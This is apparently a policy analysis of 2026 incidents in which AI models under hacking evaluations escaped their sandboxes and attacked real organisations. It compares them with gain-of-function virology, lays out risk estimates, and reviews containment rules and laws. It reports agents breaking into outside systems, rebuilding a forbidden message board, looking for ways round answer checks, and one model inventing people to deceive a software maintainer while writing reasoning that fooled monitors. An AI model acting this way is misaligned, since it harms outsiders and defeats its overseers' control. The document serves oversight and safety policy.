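| Who built the test environment | OpenAI | Irregular | AISI |
| Who noticed first | An internal team, in late May | Anthropic, in a later review | Security staff, while the test was running |
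| From first attack on outsiders to discovery | About ten days | Up to seven months | Three days |

A simple connection check would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but would not have helped AISI, which knew the connection was open. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before use, but its models got out through previously unknown flaws. This is probably why researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

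In all three cases, the models faced tasks that they could not complete in the intended way or that appeared to have no legitimate solution. OpenAI's agents were stuck on problems that no model had solved, and some of Anthropic's could not reach their fictional targets. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent would have to go outside the limits of the task. Such tasks are one of the easiest causes to remove, but they do not fully explain the behavior, because some of AISI's agents did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the problem properly.

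OpenAI's failure to pass on its warnings looks the most avoidable. Anthropic and Irregular did not know anything was wrong until Anthropic checked, but OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, and each time the tests continued or restarted. As with the CDC and NIH accidents of 2014, the failure happened at an organisation that outsiders would have expected to handle dangerous material well.

### Rules that would have helped

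The first requirement is to verify isolation before every run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a sandbox whose only connection is to the model being tested, unless they can justify more. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out before the evaluation, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic follows the same rules internally. This search should catch any connection left open by mistake, though it may miss a flaw that the model discovers only after thousands of runs. Tests should therefore have a second barrier. OpenAI is rebuilding its network so that taking over one system no longer gives a model access to the internet. Runs also need to be isolated from one another, because OpenAI's agents accomplished far more together than any of them could have alone.

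Testers should confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, and tell the model where it may search. Anthropic originally told Claude, falsely, that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could search. The company now recommends telling the model not to use the internet, because that instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the machine. These steps take almost no effort and make misbehaviour less likely, but they don't contain a model that ignores its instructions.

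Live monitoring would have shortened all the incidents. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after its tests finished, and AISI had no monitor designed for its evaluation. Anthropic has since built a program that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

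Monitors should watch a model's actions and network traffic as well as its written reasoning. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written a persuasive case that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI found its own reasoning monitors very effective, but only in hindsight, after it had used the investigation to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which shows where data is going regardless of what the model writes.

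Someone must also have the authority and the duty to stop a test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders confirmed that something odd was happening but let the test continue. Pausing by default is much better, since a false alarm wastes only some computing time. Thousands of agents can still do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

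Paused tests need a separate rule for when they can restart. OpenAI's tests resumed in July once the software worked again, before anyone in charge understood what the agents had been doing with it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and committed to tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a redesign of its evaluations before resuming those tests. By October 1 it had made those changes and could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such conditions are useful only if someone checks that the tester has met them. In its training work, Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false positives.

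Contractors need the same checks. The same partner built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents, which happened over several months, so one inspection early in the year might have prevented most of them. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its new rules. A commitment is weaker than an inspection, though the company also plans more rigorous checks on its suppliers. AISI is a harder case because it is a government body that judges Anthropic's models. If a developer could withhold a model whenever it disliked the tester's security, it could use that power to delay an unwelcome test. It would be better if someone other than the companies AISI examines set its containment rules.

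Protecting a model's weights guards against their being copied out or stolen, which would be worse than what happened in 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it first disclosed. But OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and the versions used in tests, like helpful-only models, are especially worth stealing. OpenAI quarantined the weights of its research model and is tightening access to the weights of its other models. Anthropic runs its hacking tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. Before the incidents came to light, it had already reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights and begun blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

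### Stricter precautions for stronger models

AISI's experience is the best argument for a graded system like biosafety levels. Its internet policy suited the models of a year or two earlier, and nothing forced the institute to review it when better models arrived. Tests also go out of date quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A model that can get through such a network may also be better at escaping a sandbox.

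OpenAI has the beginnings of a graded system. It requires monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, which may have what the company calls cyber-critical capabilities, the requirement extends to every use of the model with tools. A complete system would also specify the isolation, staffing and approval required at each level.

A virologist usually knows roughly what an organism can do before choosing the laboratory, but AI developers run these tests because they do not know what a new model can do. A developer could deal with this by starting each new model at or above the containment level used for its most capable predecessor, and relaxing the precautions only after testing.

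The level of containment should depend on what the model could do, not on how well its developer expects it to behave. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement, but 30% is still too high to justify weaker containment. By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

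### Does isolation make the tests worse?

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers look things up, download tools and use other people's services, so a sealed test could understate what a model would do for them. A model may also recognise an isolated test more easily and behave differently. Anthropic raised this problem in July and called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

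The incidents weaken this objection somewhat, because they show that an open connection can also spoil a test. OpenAI's agents went online to look for answers. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of whether a model can break into the software it was given, although the break-in itself revealed a great deal about what the models could do. The models also described what they met as simulated even when it was real, as Mythos 5 did while attacking a real company.

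Testers can also give agents much of what an attacker would use without opening the whole internet. AISI gave its agents internet access mainly so that they could download tools, but testers can load many of those tools in advance or allow only selected connections. AISI already had detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

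To learn what a model would attempt, a tester can simulate the entire outside world. In its study of GPT-6 Astra, AISI used another language model to invent the responses of every website, person and computer that the agent dealt with. The agent could create fake identities and attack software projects without affecting anyone. Because the simulator decides whether an attack works, this method can show that a model is willing to attack, but it can't reliably show whether the attack would succeed against a real network.

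A model may also behave worse in a simulation because it treats the victims as imaginary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this in simulated versions of AISI's original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, and recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

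Some tests will still need the live internet, such as those measuring whether a model can keep an operation going for days on services that change and are actively defended. Anthropic will consider such tests by outside evaluators if it can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model exceeds its limits. This is sensible, but it will be hard to do, since Mythos 5's reasoning would have fooled some of the company's monitors. A tester that cannot meet this condition should accept a less realistic measurement, because the people who run and use those services never agreed to take part.

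## How far does the comparison with virology hold?

After the break-ins of July 2026, the comparison with virology moved from specialist journals and forums to the opinion pages. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) likened the news about AI to an earlier "pandemic-causing tech disaster", a phrase that assumes COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. Biosecurity researchers had already made the comparison more carefully. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, including Thomas Inglesby, who supported the 2014 funding pause, see "a ready parallel" with dual-use research. They advise testers to assess what a model can do instead of working from a list of pathogens, and to start with abilities that could help cause a pandemic. But they are writing about models trained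 on biological data and what users might do with them, so their parallel does not cover a test that accidentally attacks outsiders.

Others accept only part of the comparison. A forum post, *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?*, argued that deliberate misuse is probably a greater worry in AI than in biology, and accidental release a smaller one. Its example was a component trained to interfere with the training of any model that contained it. The author could not see how the component would escape unless someone deliberately installed it. This view was reasonable for a component, but the 2026 incidents showed that it is wrong for agents connected to tools.

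### Would the danger exist without the experiment?

Most dangerous-capability evaluations resemble the routine testing of natural viruses, which the 2014 pause did not cover. If Fouchier had cancelled his experiment, his virus would not have existed, and perhaps nothing like it ever would have. An AI company that cancels an evaluation usually still has the model, and may sell it while knowing less about it.

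This is the strongest reason to treat the two fields differently, but it has limits. Surveillance laboratories test viruses that arose naturally, whereas AI models are made by their developers. The fact that a model already has an ability can justify measuring that ability, but not the training that produced it.

Some tests also add a new danger, and these most resemble the ferret studies. Harmful fine-tuning gave gpt-oss some new biological ability, model organisms have harmful traits by design, and new attack datasets can help someone train a different model.

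Removing safeguards falls somewhere in between. The models in Anthropic's three July incidents had been through safety training, but the company had switched off the filters and monitoring it applies to public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what the models did. The hacking ability therefore already existed, but a version that could freely use it on strangers existed only for testing. OpenAI's case is less favourable still, because the company never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Without the test, OpenAI's customers would not have faced that danger.

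### How a virus spreads and how a model does

A flu virus copies itself in each person it infects and spreads to the next without anyone's help. Anyone who obtains the file containing a model's weights can copy it perfectly at almost no cost, but running a large model takes expensive computers.

A virus that escapes a laboratory can also die out, but a leaked file does not, and its owner cannot recall it. Gryphon Scientific's assessment for the US government found that only a small minority of laboratory accidents with even the most contagious flu viruses would cause a local outbreak, and that few of those outbreaks would become pandemics. Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to NSABB in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). Harmful code can even spread without anyone meaning to copy it. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*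 pointed out that developers train language models on code posted online, so a published experiment may become part of later models.

The greatest difference in accident risk is that a model can act. Laboratories mostly fail through human mistakes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) attributes 86 of 128 incidents reported to NIH to human error. The open connection in Anthropic's tests was the same sort of mistake. But a virus stays in a freezer that someone has left unlocked, while a model in a hacking test searches for a way into other machines and is therefore much more likely to find what its testers have overlooked.

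On the other hand, testers can switch a model off, while an infected laboratory worker who has gone home is much harder to contain. AI companies keep this advantage only as long as the model runs on machines they control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on OpenAI's computers.

Casagrande's team found that a stolen virus is much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected worker, because laboratories monitor their staff's health and can isolate them. One covert release that infected a member of the public every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. Similarly, the tester would have no way to monitor stolen model weights, and a better sandbox would make no difference.

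### Money and commercial pressure

The US government had leverage over the ferret studies because it was paying for them. Both were subcontracts under a single NIH award, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. AI companies fund most of their own tests from sales and investment. No outside funder reviews the plans first, so a rule enforced by withholding grants would miss nearly all of these tests.

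Commercial incentives also differ from academic ones. Virologists build careers on publishing experiments, which encourages them to run more. A company gains little from discovering that its product is dangerous, since the discovery may force it to add safeguards or delay a launch. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, warn that companies have an incentive to test too little or to under-report what they find. Four of the eight companies they examined in June 2025 had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

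A pause on testing modelled on virology's 2014 pause could therefore backfire. Virologists lost work they wanted to do, but a company told to stop dangerous tests might save money and release the model anyway. A pause on testing would make sense only if the untested models also stayed off the market.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Virologists tried to settle their dispute by estimating the risk. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the number of people it would kill. They took the infection rate from US records of work on select agents, which showed four infections acquired in BSL-3 laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that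 escaped control. Together these figures imply a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill 1% to 60% of those it infected. In a population of seven billion, these rates give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths (their article gives 2 million and 1.4 billion, which do not match its inputs). They estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, which is an average over all possible outcomes, in nearly all of which nobody dies.

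In January 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, answered with a calculation for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections had involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He then made these reductions:

- a factor of 10 for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs
- 65% for vaccination, and 80% of what remained for prompt antiviral drugs
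- a factor of 100 in the chance of onward spread, because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus
- another factor of 100 for quarantine
- a factor of 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infected worker, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | Below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
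| Both together | 0.01% to 0.1% per year | Less than once in 33 billion years |

The results differ by a factor of about 40 million. A factor of 2,000 comes from the chance of an infection, and a factor of 20,000 comes from the chance that it spreads. The last three reductions on Fouchier's list account for all of the 20,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of 10 for containment and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated that drugs and vaccination would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection early. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice, because many workers in the original records had already had vaccines and drugs. Fouchier also inferred too much from a record with no viral infections, because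 an event that nobody has seen in N laboratory-years could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/N. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15%, close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

Their best objection is that Fouchier's multiplication treats the precautions as independent, when a single unnoticed exposure can get past most of them. In three recent accidents at the CDC, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory believing it to be harmless or free of the deadly strain. The laboratory's sealed cabinets could not protect the people who received it, and those people had no reason to take drugs or go into quarantine.

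Fouchier was right that an average BSL-3 laboratory is a poor guide to his own, and his critics agreed that a risk assessment should make some allowance for the extra precautions. They had also listed reasons why their own figures might be too high, including that spread between ferrets does not guarantee spread between people. Buhnerkempe and Gostic compared 240 ferret and human studies because scientists doubted how well ferret results predict spread between people. The death rate was also very uncertain, with a range of 1% to 60%. Still, a claim of one accident in 33 billion years needs much stronger evidence than a series of assumed reductions in risk.

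### What Gryphon's assessment added

Gryphon compared altered viruses with natural ones and mostly avoided estimating absolute risk. This let Gryphon identify which experiments mattered. For bird flu, only greater transmissibility raised the risk, because the natural strains spread too poorly between people to cause a pandemic. The worst combination of traits was pandemic-level transmissibility in a flu virus that killed at least 5% of the people it infected. Casagrande's summary ranks such a virus above every natural strain then known. All other combinations posed less risk than the 1918 flu.

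This was an advance on arguing about gain-of-function research as a whole. But a ratio can mislead without a baseline, as an NSABB working group pointed out in its draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016). A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large one may. Gryphon had also chosen the 1918 virus as its main standard for pandemic flu, and almost any change looks minor by comparison.

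Gryphon did offer one rough absolute estimate. It knew of no laboratory infections in about 100 mostly seasonal-flu laboratories over 20 years, so it supposed that three had gone unseen. At that rate, all 100 laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used Gryphon's numbers to estimate expected deaths from a transmissible bird flu:

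1. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.15% a year.
2. Gryphon's figures for a SARS laboratory cut this to 3% of its value, or 0.0045%.
3. Gryphon gave each infection about a 0.4% chance of causing a pandemic, which makes 1.8 in ten million per laboratory-year.
4. Klotz assumed a pandemic that infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those people, about 90 million.

One pandemic in 5.6 million laboratory-years, with 90 million deaths per pandemic, averages out to 16 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz, who wanted a ban on the research, thought the real figure might be 50 times higher, because he believed Gryphon had counted an unnecessary step between infection and pandemic. He also complained that a long waiting time like this one makes a risk sound acceptable.

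His estimate of 16 deaths is far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but far above Fouchier's figure. Fouchier's probability implies fewer than 0.05 deaths per laboratory-year, even when multiplied by the worst death toll in the 2014 article. Three years of argument and a thousand-page study had identified the most dangerous experiments but had not established how much risk they posed.

### The same sum for AI tests

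Anthropic's July review makes it possible to attempt the same calculation for AI. In six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one escape in 23,500 runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^23,500, or about 63%.

This is not a general rate. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because Claude could have reached the internet in them, and it did not state in its July account how many had a live connection. If only a tenth did, the rate among those would be one in 2,350. The first search also missed an incident, which the company reported in September.

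The failures were not independent either. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, and all six went through one contractor's misconfigured systems. Counting three incidents instead of six runs lowers the chance of an escape in 23,500 runs from 63% to 39%, and counting the misconfiguration as a single event lowers it to 15%. But the same mistake would then tend to cause several escapes together, so the lower percentage understates the harm to the people affected.

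Models also change, and a newer one than the three involved in the six runs may be better at getting out or more willing to stop. Results also differ enormously between testers. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that ten of AISI's 122 runs were bad, or one in 12. That is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, though AISI counted more kinds of misbehaviour and had deliberately left the internet on. A rate per run would mean very little for OpenAI, because thousands of its agents were working together.

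Even if 141,006 runs produced no escapes, the true rate could still be as high as one in 47,000, by the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier. At that rate, a company running millions of tests could expect many escapes.

The harm from each escape is even less certain. The worst of Anthropic's July incidents exposed several hundred rows of a company's data. Virologists can at least base their estimates of death tolls on past pandemics, while AI researchers have only a handful of break-ins, none of which is known to have caused a catastrophe. They can infer almost nothing from these about the worst that could happen.

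Suppose, for illustration, that a typical escape does $1 million of damage. At one escape in 23,500 runs, each run costs outsiders about $43 on average. Now suppose that one escape in 10,000 does $1 trillion of damage. The average cost rises a hundredfold, to about $4,300 a run. We cannot tell from six escapes which case is true. Testers can lower the escape rate by checking connections, but they also need to limit what an escaped model could reach or do.

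### What the results have been used for

Dangerous tests of AI models have affected decisions within months. OpenAI released gpt-oss after its tests of harmful fine-tuning suggested that an attacker would gain little. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the risk after biological and other weapons-related tests. The earlier Claude 3 Opus had not reached even the company's most conservative biological thresholds.

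These decisions are good evidence that the tests are useful, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, but concluded that the tests did not strongly show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They also found some published thresholds hard to interpret. In one trial, people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or 125%, and did not say whether a score that high was possible.

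Results can also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial that found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models might have reassured people that the need for practical skill was keeping everyone safe. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better. Part of the barrier was therefore the models' mistakes, and a finding from 2025 is a poor basis for a release decision now.

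The benefits of gain-of-function research took longer to appear and are harder to trace. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2024 and found that the riskier experiments had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement that these experiments could be dangerous, but no broad agreement on how far they had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

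The benefits depend on the experiment. According to Casagrande's summary, flu viruses that grow faster are essential for making enough vaccine with present methods, and making coronaviruses more harmful to animals is the only way to produce some of the animal models used to test drugs. NSABB's working group accepted both benefits but noted that Gryphon had found few unique benefits for pandemic flu. Gryphon also had not estimated how likely any benefit was, so nobody could compare the benefits directly with the risks.

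Surveillance was the main practical benefit that supporters claimed for the ferret studies. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of the known mutations in local H5N1 viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those viruses were more dangerous than others. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked one of the best-known warning mutations, so a laboratory looking for that mutation might have dismissed the strain.

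They also noticed that Fouchier's defence implied the experiment was less useful as well as safer. He had argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread poorly among people. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter of what they had estimated, which is still very high, and three of every four warnings based on the mutations would be false.

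AI testers face a milder version of this problem, since a harmless imitation of an attack may predict less than a real attack would. But they have the advantage of being able to test the actual model that people will use. The organisation that gets the result can also add a safeguard or delay the release, without waiting years for a vaccine maker. That benefit disappears if the organisation would release the model regardless of the result.

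### When a safer test is enough

Critics of gain-of-function research argued that it was a mistake to compare its benefits with doing nothing. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, wanted risky experiments to go ahead only if safer ones could not provide the same benefit. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) traces this argument to the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report, which protect people who take part in medical experiments. Lipsitch and his co-authors acknowledged that neither text was written for laboratory accidents, but thought the principle applied more widely. The principle applies equally to AI tests whose effects could reach people outside the experiment.

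Virologists can often use computer models, isolated parts of a virus or weakened strains instead of the dangerous virus itself. The nearest equivalent in AI is a proxy task, which requires similar skills without the dangerous subject matter. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulation. A tester can push a model as hard as possible on such a task without producing a record of how to make a weapon.

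Proxy tasks are most useful when the model fails. Ho and Berg consider a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score ambiguous, because real weapons work involves equipment, materials and physical skill that a written test leaves out. It therefore makes sense to start with the harmless task, elicit the model's best performance, and move to a more realistic and more dangerous test only if the model succeeds. Many standard question sets are no longer useful for this screening, because current models score near the top on them.

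Weaker models are a good substitute for testing a method. To learn whether a detector can find a hidden loyalty, researchers can plant a harmless one in a small model, as Højmark and colleagues did with preferences about coding style. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* asked whether such work should stay within very simple simulated worlds. That would be safe, but it would reveal little about how language models behave. A weaker model also cannot show how much the newest one can do, as the reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial made clear.

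Harmful fine-tuning is hardest to replace with other tests when a company plans to publish a model's weights. Attackers will then be able to train the model themselves, and the company's only chance to find out what they would get is before release. The case for harmful fine-tuning is much weaker when a model is closed and its users cannot retrain it. Testing a helpful-only version on proxy tasks is then usually enough, and it doesn't require teaching the model anything new. The exception is a closed model that a capable thief is likely to steal, because the thief could retrain it too.

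## Which laws and public commitments already cover this research?

An AI company can remove a model's safeguards and set it to attack computers as a test without asking anyone's permission. Five laws and commitments come closest to governing such a test: state laws in California, New York and Illinois; the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice; and a voluntary accord with the White House.

| | Covers tests on unreleased models? | Containment duties | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
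|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Partly, through the company's own safety framework | Whatever the framework promises | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Partly, as in California | As in California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Partly, as in California | As in California, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
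| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed | Security for the model and its infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Depends on standards due January 31, 2027 | Depends on the same standards | No deadline widely reported | None |

### California's law and the unreleased model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The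 incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes risks from developing and storing a model, so it covers unreleased models. The framework must also explain how the company secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law also protects employees who handle such risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation.

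SB 53 sets no standard for a sandbox, for monitoring or for stopping a test. A company can easily comply by promising little in its framework, but can be fined if it promises more and falls short. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

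The public learns even less about a model used only in tests. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, but giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Anthropic could therefore give Irregular an unreleased model without publishing a report on it. OpenAI never planned to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so it might never have needed a report.

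### Were the summer escapes reportable?

SB 53 requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

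The categories for model weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and no one has reported either from the escapes. The law associates unsupervised cyberattacks with catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The remaining question is deception, where OpenAI's case is the most arguable. Its agents rebuilt their message board after staff had erased it, and some looked for a way around a check on how they had found their answers. The test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But using a forbidden channel is not necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI could argue that a break-in that took a limited amount of data did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the summer's clearest case of deception, the Mythos 5 agent invented several people during AISI's test, but it did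 so to deceive an outside software maintainer, not the model's developer.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That is probably the better reading of the law. The gap also seems deliberate, since a 2025 California Assembly analysis lists an amendment that narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Near misses therefore fall outside those categories, even when they reveal a lot about how the next accident could happen.

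If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. On June 27, its responders traced an alert to agents moving through the company's network. If that counted as discovery, the report would have been due on July 12, while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. If discovery came on July 20, when staff connected a later alert to the break-in, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. The 24-hour deadline would have applied only if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

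The report could have been brief, since it needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Californians could not have obtained it through a public-records request, though the state can pass such reports to the legislature or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymised annual summary.

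Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that Governor Gavin Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also wants a stronger law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 a critical first step in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, but say California must make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

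### Faster reports in New York and Illinois

New York signed the final version of its RAISE Act in March 2026. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large company must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and, in some cases, its owners. The filing requirement registers developers but gives the department no say over particular experiments.

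Illinois has the same 72-hour limit. It also requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Its most important addition is an annual audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An auditor could ask whether a company had followed its own containment rules, which no one outside OpenAI could check before July.

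The shorter deadline would probably not have helped with the summer's escapes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely follows both states' definitions. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face does not count as a critical safety incident, neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline requires a company to report it.

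### The EU's exemption for research

The EU AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold but do not have to wait for approval.

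The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. It sets a reporting deadline for each type of incident, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission within five days of learning that its model was involved. If the code covered the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI learned of its models' role on July 20, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 25.

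The code may not have covered it, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before a company puts them on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers think the exemption puts this kind of testing beyond the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's case fits the wording well, since the main attacker was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to sell.

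The contrary argument begins with Article 55, which requires companies to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would mean little if the law covered nothing before release. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also took the view that a model's life begins with its main training run, and that later versions built from that run are part of the same model. If OpenAI's research model shared a training run with a product already sold in Europe, the Commission could treat the test as part of that product's life. The case for an exemption would be weaker still if the company ran the test on a model it already sells.

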